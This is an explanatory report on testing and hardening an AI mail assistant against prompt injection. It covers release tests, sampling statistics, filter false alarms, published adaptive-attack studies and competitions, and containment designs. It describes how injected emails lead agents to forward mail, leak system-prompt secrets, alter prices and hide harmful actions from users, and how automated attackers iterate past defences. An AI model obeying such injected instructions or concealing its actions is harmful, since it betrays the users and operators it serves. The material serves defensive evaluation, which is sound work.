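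Security rules in the system prompt seem to cause fewer refusals. *SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added such rules to the prompts of coding agents. Harmful commands then succeeded in 43.6% of tests, down from 67.4%, and the agents refused an average of 0.14% of 731 harmless tasks on safety grounds. But the study did not measure how many tasks the agents completed. Counting refusals would have missed the fault in version 15, which never refused to summarise an inbox but left things out of its summaries.

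### A release test for the mail assistant

Suppose the operator wants to release prompt version 16, which has the assistant tell employees about requests in their mail but never carry them out, and a filter rule that blocks emails resembling the attacker's. The engineer could build a test from four sets of cases and write down the pass marks before running any of them. The numbers here are examples.

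| Cases | Amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's email | 300 runs | The model never tries to forward mail |
| Variants of that email | 300 texts, one run each | At most 3 attempts to forward mail |
| Ordinary tasks | 200 emails in groups | No group loses more than one pass |
| Recorded mail | 10,000 emails | The filter rule blocks none that are genuine |

The engineer should run the first two sets with the filter rule off, because the rule may otherwise block the attacker's email before it reaches the model, leaving the prompt untested. The engineer can then run the variants again with the rule on.

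Variants of the attack repeat the instruction in other words and other languages, and put it in an attachment or a saved note. The AI-written patches that Ma and colleagues tested often let some variant through, and replaying only the original email would miss this. Defenses written into the prompt have the same weakness. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), a hardened prompt cut the success rate of injections from 61% to 14%, but injections rewritten to defeat it succeeded 43% of the time.

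For ordinary tasks, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed test set that covers the product's main jobs and every failure seen so far, rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The colleague's request for figures by noon would become a permanent test case. The test should check that the summary mentions the request and the deadline, not that it matches an old summary word for word.

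The groups matter because an average can hide the fault. Suppose 10 of the 200 stored emails contain a colleague's request, and version 15 leaves the request out of eight of those summaries. If version 14 passed on 190 emails, including all ten in this group, version 15 would pass on 182. The overall drop from 95% to 91% looks like noise, but the group's score drops from ten to two. *CASPER* (2026) follows earlier researchers in recommending such groups, called slices, as the right level for judging a change. A single failure proves little when the model's answers vary, and an overall score is too coarse.

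Because both versions summarised the same emails, the engineer can also count the results that changed. Here eight went from pass to fail and none went the other way. If the edit had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely in either direction, and all eight would have gone the same way only about once in 128 times. A small test set can therefore be enough to detect a large, one-sided effect.

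Commey suggests a standing set of 50 to 200 test cases, which is small enough to run on every change, but estimates that detecting a five-point difference in pass rates takes 400 to 600 cases per version. That estimate is about right for an assistant that passes a little over 90% of its cases, but one that passes about half would need nearly 1,600 per version.

Operators who build prompts from shared paragraphs, or modules, have more to test. According to *Instruction Bleed* (2026), adding one module means retesting all the existing ones, because instructions can interfere with each other. A prompt with 12 modules has 66 pairs that might conflict, and a library of 10,000 has about 50 million, so operators of large systems can test only a sample.

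The recorded mail shows what employees receive, which the engineer's own examples may not reflect. Cisco tests its filter rules in much the same way. The recorded emails are not labelled, so a person has to read each one the rule blocks and decide whether it was genuine. The engineer can also read a sample of the summaries that differ most between versions 14 and 16.

Engineers have to set the pass marks before testing, because anyone who keeps trying will eventually get a clean result by chance. Suppose twenty different wordings of the fix each still let the attack through 1% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of blocking the attack in all of 300 runs, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 63%. In Li's experiments on changing judges, a common monitoring test that checked after every new observation raised a false alarm on 75% of streams where nothing had changed.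 The engineer can avoid this by choosing a wording first and then running the final test once, on cases not used to choose it.

### What 300 clean runs support

If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

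If an attack never succeeds in 300 test runs, its success rate is probably below about 1%. With only 30 runs, the limit is about 10%. The same rule applies to false alarms, so if a new filter rule blocks none of 10,000 genuine emails, its false-alarm rate on similar mail is probably below 0.03%.

An upper bound of 1% is little reassurance when an attacker can send email for free. If the true rate were 1%, at least one of 150 independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. To be confident that this probability is below 10%, the engineer would need to bound the rate below 0.07%, which takes about 4,300 clean runs. The true rate may be much lower than 1%, but 300 runs aren't enough to establish that.

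These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. The 300 replays of one email nearly meet these assumptions, so they measure that email's success rate fairly well for that model and those settings. An adaptive attacker violates the assumptions by learning from each failure, which can raise the chance of success on later attempts.

An average success rate also doesn't show which texts work. Suppose 3 of the 300 variants succeed, which is within the pass mark. Each of the 300 might work one time in a hundred, or three might work every time, and an attacker who finds one of those three can send it to every employee. The engineer should therefore rerun each successful variant many times before accepting the result.

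### A million requests with 100 attacks

Because attacks are rare, a filter can also flag far more harmless emails than attacks. Suppose the mail assistant handles a million emails, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail would flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless emails.

| | Emails | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
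| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking each one for a minute would take a person about four weeks, and by then the reviewer might well be dismissing alarms without reading them. Blocking flagged mail without review stops 95 attacks but loses almost 10,000 genuine emails.

Catching the other five attacks would barely change this. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall to about one in 10,000 before half the alarms were real. By the 3/n rule, the engineer would have to test a filter on about 30,000 harmless emails without a false alarm to show that it is that good. Zero false alarms on 125 harmless prompts is compatible with a rate as high as 2.9%, or 29,000 in the million.

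A filter can score well on standard tests even if it flags every harmless prompt. Gakh and Bahsi's test set had 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, whereas most real traffic is harmless. They point out that a filter that flagged everything would have scored 95.6% on F1, so they gave false alarms much more weight.

An operator can also make false alarms less disruptive. The filter could let the assistant summarize a suspicious email but disable its sending tool for that conversation. A false alarm would then delay the employee by a few seconds, since they have to send one reply themselves. The filter would still have to block emails that aim to distort the summary.

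### How much to test in an emergency

Most of the release test is quick, since a few hundred model calls run in parallel take minutes. Commey roughly estimates that a program can check 1,000 answers in seconds, while a model acting as judge takes hours, and people take days and cost over $1,000. Writing the variants and reading the results takes longer than running the calls, so the operator needs to have the ordinary tasks and the recorded mail ready before an attack arrives.

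How much testing the operator can skip depends on what protects users in the meantime. If the sending tool is already off, the forwarding attack can't use it, and the engineer can spend the afternoon testing version 16. Switching off the tool needs little testing because code outside the model gives the same result each time. The engineer mainly has to check every way the assistant could send mail.

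The choice is harder if customers depend on the tool and the operator won't switch it off. The old prompt, which let the attacker's email through in 12 of 200 tries, then stays live during testing, so a shorter test makes sense. A hundred replays with no successful attack would support a success rate below 3%, half the old one. Twenty ordinary emails would have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that affects 15% of summaries, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that affects 1%. The shorter test can therefore catch a widespread fault, but it can't show that the new prompt is as good as the old one.

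The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily they can be undone. An employee can usually still find a missed request in the inbox, but nobody can recall an email that has reached a stranger. This favours releasing a prompt fix after the short test and finishing the remaining tests the same day, while being ready to return to version 14 with the sending tool switched off if the fix fails. The argument is weaker for a filter rule that deletes mail, because employees can't complain about messages they never saw. The operator could start such a rule in shadow mode, as Cisco does with retrained filters, or put the blocked mail in a folder that employees can open.

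## Experiments on whether fixes hold against adapting attackers

The release test for version 16 uses the original email and 300 variants that the engineer prepared in advance. A real attacker can send an email, notice that nothing came back, reword it and try again. Researchers have imitated such attackers with programs and people, and most defences do much worse against them than against fixed texts.

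Most of the attacking programs run the same loop. A language model writes several candidate attacks, and the program sends them to the defended system and scores how close each one came to its goal. The model then uses the scores to rewrite the best candidates. The loop ends when an attack works or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, two of which mainly target jailbreaks. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the defences' designers had reported near-zero attack success rates. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, and succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the 12. The table covers the prompt-injection defences for which they give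 a comparable rate.

| Kind of fix | Defence | Cases in which an adaptive attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Retrained model | StruQ | All |
| Retrained model | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

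The prompt defences resemble what the mail assistant's engineer might write in the first hour. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Static attacks from the AgentDojo test environment got past these two defences in as few as 1% of cases. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls, since the outside text must have caused them.

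Some of the rise from 1% to 95% comes from the number of tries, because even an attack that rarely works will probably succeed if repeated often enough. Success rates for single attempts and repeated attempts therefore measure different things.

The attacking programs also had advantages that an outsider might lack. Against the filters, they received the filter's confidence score after each try, and they had plenty of computing power. People did well with less information. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, the participants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search program broke 69%.

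Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one limited part of a defence, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. For the mail assistant, a filter rule may well block the original attacker's next few emails, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to stop someone who keeps trying.

### How much the choice of test matters

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. They tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with each of seven defences in turn and recorded the most successful attack of each type. Averaged over the defences, these attacks succeeded in 21.7% of cases when fixed and 41.8% when adaptive. The gap was 11.5 percentage points on another small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

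The two rates come from different cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing costs, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because they were vulnerable. Any attack does better on vulnerable cases. For instance, a fixed attack that works on 84 of the 420 cases (20%) might work on 20 of the 40 most vulnerable (50%) without any adaptation. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the 20-point gap is due to adaptation.

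Stronger attackers could also have widened the gap. Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases, while the attacks here succeeded in at most 50%. The two tests used different models and attacking programs, so neither figure is a fixed property of the defence.

The researchers also built a defence that retrains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. They trained it on attacks from a simulated attacker rewarded for variety as well as success. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded in less than 10% of cases. The average success rates were 2.92% for one model and 3.75% for the other, which would be 7 and 9 successes if each attack ran on 40 cases.

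This is promising because a check against the user's request doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. But the defence's developers also chose the attacks, and MetaSecAlign's 2% on fixed attacks looked promising too until other researchers attacked it.

An attack program can also fail because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026), another retraining defence, tested its models with an existing attack program. In most set-ups the program never scored above zero, so it had no partial successes to learn from. The paper left these runs out of its robustness results, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

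### An output filter that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine set-ups, from no defence to all the defences together, on an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assistant's system prompt contained three secrets, including a database access ID. An attacking program tried to extract them through ordinary chat messages, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the answers. It made more than 20,000 attacks across all nine set-ups.

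Without any defence, the assistant revealed everything within ten rounds. The next table shows when the leak score reached at least 0.9 out of 1 with each defence used alone. Each secret counts for 0.3.

| Defence | Round | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the user's input | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 | 2,470 |
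| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| Filtering the output in code | Never in 500 rounds | 5,000 |

A short test would have missed most of the leakage. In the first 25 rounds, the prompt with security rules at both ends leaked in 0.4% of attacks and never scored above 0.05. The larger leaks each came suddenly, after a long period in which almost nothing worked. The 3/n rule for clean runs doesn't cover sudden jumps like these.

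The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three more times alone and three times with the other defences, and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The finding of zero leaks shows only that the filter reliably stops exact matches, because the scoring program checks for almost the same thing as the filter. The scoring program counts a leak if an answer contains one of the secrets, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt, and the filter would already have blocked nearly any such answer. As the researchers acknowledge, both programs could miss a secret that the model disclosed in reworded or encoded form.

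That is still useful for an operator with a password in its prompt, although Deep and colleagues advise removing it. The test does not cover attacks hidden in emails or web pages, attacks spread over several messages, or harmful actions taken through tools. It also gives no count of harmless answers that the filter blocked.

The mail assistant couldn't use the same filter against the forwarding attack. Its private information is the employee's mail, which belongs in summaries for the employee and sometimes in replies, so a list of forbidden strings can't distinguish those uses from theft. The nearest equivalent is code that checks who will receive a message, or waits for the employee to approve it, before sending it.

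Six of the seven researchers list addresses at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the seventh lists one at the University of Michigan. The paper recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified them. The company's commercial interest is a reason to discount that recommendation, but the paper's finding that prompt defences failed agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found.

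One result complicates the paper's conclusion that defences relying on the model always break. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a secret, since the highest score was 0.1 and a single secret scores 0.3. This was a single run, but it suggests that combining imperfect defences can give an operator time to write a proper code change.

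### A public competition

Large competitions test the same models against many attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes one in which 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models produced over 60,000 successes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer one, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, they had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, also keep its final answer from revealing this to the user.

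Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Several companies whose models were tested supplied researchers and sponsorship, but participants saw the models under random names, which makes favouritism less likely.

A model can have a low attack success rate per attempt and still be broken in many scenarios. People broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results (35%), with about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario on average. An operator who saw only the 0.5% success rate per attempt might think the model nearly safe. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that people were running out of working attacks.

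Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, but the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Replayed attacks sometimes failed even on the model they had first worked on, which is another reason to replay a known attack many times after a fix.

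Newer models do far better against these attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The models may have become much harder to attack, or the old attacks may have become easier to recognise.

### Retraining against an automated attacker

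OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to fix prompt injection by retraining. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it to attack, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A program picks an ordinary task, such as searching mail, and one of several defending models to carry it out.
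2. The program pauses the defender at some point, usually a tool call, and lets the attacker edit one tool result or a few unprotected files.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, much as OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser does, and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything a real attacker couldn't.
5. The defender continues. The attacker earns a reward if its goal was met, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task.

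Both sides learn from the result. In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training it against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the model had done more than memorise attacks, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. It resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition except one, which the researchers judged to be a grading error.

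OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack each model directly in the competition's scenarios. Its success rate, averaged over attempts, fell with each model generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. Some new attacks therefore still worked on GPT-5.6, although the recorded ones no longer did. OpenAI left its other safeguards off for this test, so the complete product should be harder to attack.

The main limitation is that GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so testing it with GPT-Red favours the model. A different attacker might find a weakness that GPT-Red misses.

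Other work suggests that this worry is justified. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an experiment that added automatically generated attacks, most of them close to two templates, to a model's training. After this, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also cites Anthropic's account of a model whose early versions had learned to recognise injections in tool results but became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted.

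A fix can also lower the average attack success rate while leaving most vulnerabilities open. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which the PI-Guard filter lowered the success rate more than two other defences, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked, and an attacker needs only one working method.

In an emergency, these results help most operators mainly in choosing a model. If the mail assistant still runs on an older model, moving to GPT-5.6 might reduce the risk more than any new sentence in the prompt, but the operator would have to retest the whole assistant.

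### The same model against a stronger attacker

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that the existing tests had become too easy for the models. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses one set of tools for a user's task but also has access to an unrelated set. The attacker can edit the last tool result and succeeds only if the agent calls one of the unrelated tools with exactly the right inputs. In their example, the agent books a tutoring session for a student while the attacker tries to make it log a particular blood pressure reading.

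The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. The agents share notes and can see the best attempts so far. Each agent has 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. The table shows the share of scenarios in which no attempt worked, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
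|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 7% | 1% | 1% |

An unchanged Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 82% of scenarios when the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but in only 31% when they ran on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With 100 scenarios, a 51-point drop is far too large to be chance. A fix that passes a thorough test this year can therefore become less effective without any change to the product, because attackers will have better models next year. A test record should name the attacking model and its budget so that readers can interpret the result.

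Allowing more attempts also helped the attacker. The attacker broke 13 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon in the first 150 attempts and 21 more in the next 170.

The attackers also did better when they recorded what worked. In the table, they use a fixed list of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. In a separate run, Gemini 4 Argon started attacking with an empty list and added its successes as it went. Gemini 3.8 Flash then resisted in 5% of scenarios instead of 34%. This is closer to how a persistent attacker would work, reusing what broke one company's mail assistant against the next.

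These figures don't estimate how often a real product would leak data, because the goals were harmless and Google's defences outside the model were off. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether models follow instructions from the wrong source at all. A model may refuse to send a stranger a password because the request looks like theft, but still obey the same stranger's innocent requests. The researchers also point out that several innocent actions can add up to a harmful one.

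This matters for the mail assistant if it can do more than send mail. A well-trained model might refuse to forward private messages to an outsider because that looks suspicious, but marking a message as read looks harmless and could still make an employee miss a deadline.

In a small additional test with Google's outside defences on, an attacker running on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 attempts in each. An existing open-source attack program broke 2 of the 80. Resistance was far higher than the 1% in the main test, but the goals, attacker and budget also differed, so the test can't show how much the outside defences contributed.

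### What the attackers could see and do

The studies differ in ways that affect how far their results apply to a live product.

| Study | What the attacker could see | Budget | Goal | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Results, often scores, sometimes the model's internals | Large | Unwanted actions or forbidden text | One defence at a time |
| He, Wang and colleagues | The result of each attempt | Repeated revisions | Unwanted actions | One defence at a time, on small models |
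| Deep and colleagues | The assistant's answers | Up to 5,000 attacks per run | Secrets in the prompt | A chat assistant with different defences |
| Dziemian and colleagues | The conversation and the agent's response | About 272,000 attempts over 13 models | Harmful actions, usually hidden from the user | Models in simulated tasks |
| Wallace and colleagues | Part of the task, and often the agent's full response | Limited attempts per attack | Data theft and other harm | Models without outside safeguards |
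| Kurakin and colleagues | The agent's actions but not its reasoning | 320 attempts per scenario | Harmless, irrelevant actions | Models without outside safeguards, apart from one small test |

An outsider who emails the mail assistant sees much less than any of these attackers. If the attack fails, they receive nothing, so they can't tell whether a filter caught the email, the model ignored it or the employee never opened the assistant. This would slow them down a great deal.

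An attacker may not need to learn from the target, though. If the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can buy an account and practise on their own mailbox, with the same prompt, filter and model as the victim. If the assistant is internal to one company, the attacker can build an imitation on a similar model. In the competition, attacks often carried over from one model to another, especially those that beat the strongest model.

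OpenAI ran a similar test on a real system, an AI agent that managed a vending machine business in its office, took orders through Slack and set prices. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation before attacking the live agent. It met all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one small product, but it covered the whole product while it was in use.

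Operators should therefore give the attacking program full feedback when they test a fix, even though real attackers might not have it. A fix that survives has a margin of safety. If it fails, the operator has to judge whether outsiders could get the same feedback, which they usually can if the product is on public sale.

### Fixes tested before and after

Most of these experiments test general defences, but an operator in an emergency has one known attack and one change meant to stop it. A few studies come closer by testing a system with and without a particular fix.

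*LLMail-Inject* (2025) comes close to the right design for testing whether fixes hold. It describes a public challenge in which participants, who knew which defences they faced, emailed a simulated mail assistant and tried to make it call a tool. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences that had failed and ran the challenge again. Comparing the phases would still be difficult, because attackers also had time to learn. A cleaner design would have the same attackers target the old and new versions at the same time.

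Text fixes have had mixed results. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested patches to the skill files that agents load. Across five skills and six models, the attack worked in 13 of 30 runs before the patches and 3 of 30 afterwards. In one of the remaining failures, the patch correctly told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model ignored it. In the other two, the agents acted before reaching the new rule, which was in a troubleshooting section. The position of a new line in the mail assistant's prompt could matter for the same reason.

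In the tests of multi-agent medical systems in *The Model Knows Better* (2026), hardening the system prompt changed the share of harmful answers by at most five percentage points and sometimes increased it. The patches in *SkillSecurer* were more specific, which may explain why they worked better. They were also tested only against the attacks they were written for. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, a hardened prompt lost much of its benefit once the injections were rewritten to defeat it.

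Patches aimed at the conditions that make an attack possible can also help. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) presents one patch for each of seven families of attack, such as a check that the agent has authority before it takes a privileged action. The patches lowered the success rate of replayed attacks by 36 points on average, but two families still succeeded about 33 points more often than the other five. Because the attacks were replayed, the study doesn't show how an attacker would respond to the patches.

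The best evidence on released fixes concerns code. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) installed old and new versions of four frameworks for building agents and tested whether each fix restored the rule that the flaw had broken. One framework, PraisonAI, could load and run code from a local file when an attacker influenced which tools it used. Its developers added a check that blocks this unless the operator allows it.

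The original attack failed when Garware replayed it on the patched version, 4.6.31. But the developers had missed another place in PraisonAI's code that loaded tools, and Garware's harmless test file still ran through it. They closed that route in version 4.6.32, and the leftover flaw received its own CVE number. The fix for the original flaw also first appeared in the package one version later than the advisory listed, so users who relied on the advisory could have installed a version without it.

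The other five fixes stopped Garware's tests, which went a little beyond the published attacks. One of them fixed a flaw in CrewAI whose CVE record listed no fixed version. Other databases listed an inferred safe range of all releases after 1.10.2rc1, but Garware found that 1.11.0 was still vulnerable and 1.11.1 wasn't.

Garware picked these six cases by hand, works alone and had reported one of the flaws, so the study can't show how often fixes are incomplete. It also used prepared tests instead of an adapting attacker. Its method is still worth copying because every test includes a permitted action that should succeed, and if that action fails, the result counts as inconclusive. Otherwise a broken test would look like a successful fix. After switching off the mail assistant's sending tool, the engineer should therefore run the same test with the tool on and confirm that the test detects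 the outgoing email.

Filters in live products are harder to judge from outside. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that monitors live traffic and updates itself after each confirmed failure. The filter targets jailbreaks and harmful content, so even good results wouldn't show that the same cycle works against prompt injections in emails.

The operator of the mail assistant can run the missing comparison itself by setting up 20 invented mailboxes and giving an attacking program 150 attempts on each against version 14, then another 150 against version 16. If the program breaks 18 mailboxes with version 14 and 11 with version 16, the new prompt has helped, but not enough to justify turning the sending tool back on. If it breaks none with either version, the program is too weak to test anything, and the engineer needs a better one. Both runs must use the same attacking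 model and start from the same list of strategies, because an attacker that has practised on version 14 will do better against version 16.

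## Whether prompt injection can be patched at all

An experiment can show that a fix withstood a few hundred attempts by one attacker, but not that it will stop the next malicious email. People who think prompt injection can't be fully patched therefore argue from how language models work. The best-known version of this argument is David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which starts with a comparison to databases.

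### How engineers fixed SQL injection

Programs use the SQL language to request records from a database. Suppose a webmail service lets users search their mail by sender. When a user called Max searches for "ben", the service pastes the word into an SQL command that retrieves every message where `owner = 'max' AND sender = 'ben'`.

Max could instead type `ben' OR 'a' = 'a`. The quotation mark after "ben" ends the name early, and the condition becomes `owner = 'max' AND sender = 'ben' OR 'a' = 'a'`. Since "a" always equals "a", every message in the database meets the condition, and Max gets everyone's mail.

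A parameterised query prevents this because the service first sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the name, so the name can only fill the placeholder. The database then looks for a sender whose name is literally `ben' OR 'a' = 'a` and finds none.

The engineer doesn't have to recognise attacks or test thousands of them, because no text in the gap can change the command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that engineers dealt with other old weaknesses in a similar way. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program. Checking the length of the data and refusing to run anything stored as data worked better than trying to spot malicious input.

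The fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. According to David C, the attacks date from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of data leaks had pushed developers towards safer defaults. He warns that this could happen again as companies add language models to most of their applications.

### Why a model has no such gap

The operator's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no part reserved for data. Narisetty and colleagues add that a database can use SQL's grammar to identify which part of a line is a command. English grammar doesn't make that distinction. "Please send me the March figures" is an instruction if the employee types it, but only information if it appears in an email the employee wants summarised.

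David C therefore advises operators to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain. They should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit those tools with ordinary code. They should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failures may give early warning. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

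In its August 2026 list, OWASP similarly advises operators to assume that attackers will eventually get an instruction past the model, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Prompt injection's place in OWASP's top ten mostly reflects practitioners' judgement, because recorded incidents alone wouldn't have put it there. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded incidents to security teams' efforts to block attacks. That may be right, but the number would also be low if few attackers were trying or victims rarely noticed.

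### No guarantee, but perhaps a low success rate

David C's argument gives good reason to think that nobody can guarantee how a current model will respond to the next email, but it is of little use for estimating how often attacks succeed.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) describes agents mathematically and checks the proofs by computer. The theory lets the attacker choose how the language model behaves, so its results hold for the worst possible model. Dongol proved that marking outside text gives no protection under this assumption, because for any marking there is a possible model that reads the marked text as an instruction. Real models are much better than the worst case, and many ignore most injected commands, so marking can make attacks rarer but cannot guarantee protection.

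Like LLMs, employees receive instructions and information in the same language, and some fall for fraudulent emails, yet companies let them read their mail. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and wants users to be able to trust its browser agent as they would a careful colleague. The comparison is imperfect because employees differ from one another, while every copy of the mail assistant runs the same prompt on the same model. A malicious email that works on one copy may well work on the others.

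An operator's risk is the attack success rate multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm each success does. If 100 emails in every million are attacks and each has a 1% chance of working, the operator should expect one success per million emails. At a 0.01% chance, the operator should expect one per hundred million. Either rate may be acceptable if a success only produces a silly summary, but even the lower one may be too high if a success lets a stranger empty the company's bank account.

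### Making attacks rare and expensive

OpenAI argues that retraining can lower the success rate of prompt injection and keep it low. For its Atlas browser, it repeatedly attacks its own model and trains the model on the attacks that work. If OpenAI finds attacks faster than criminals do, each working attack will cost criminals more and last for less time, and some will presumably return to ordinary fraud.

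*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) calculates that a 50-token attack drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10²⁵⁰ possible forms, so nobody can test them all. But the attacks that work seem to use a small number of strategies, such as imitating a trusted source or disguising the text so that filters miss it. The paper sorts these strategies into six classes, which it presents as a hypothesis that new attacks might disprove. If the hypothesis is right, a model that learns to resist the strategies could also resist wordings it has never seen.

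Attackers improve too. OpenAI expects its own attacking program to get stronger as the underlying models do, and criminals' programs should as well. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the same model resisted far fewer attacks when the attacker used a better model. Attackers can also spread the cost of developing an attack, since one working email can go to every company that uses the same assistant.

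A parameterised query written in 2010 still prevents SQL injection, however good attackers' software has become, whereas a model's resistance to prompt injection declines unless its provider keeps retraining it. An operator who stays on an old model therefore faces new attacks without the benefit of newer training.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI accepts that guarantees are hard to give, and its browser agent is supposed to ask the user before it sends an email or buys something. They disagree about how much an operator can let a model do when attacks on it are rare but still possible. Retraining seems enough if a single successful attack would do little harm, but if it could do serious harm, the operator needs limits that still hold when the model obeys the attacker.

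### Containment by design

Containment means building the application so that an attacker who controls the model's output still can't do much with it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They accept that such an agent can't do every task, and describe six designs that give up some flexibility for security.

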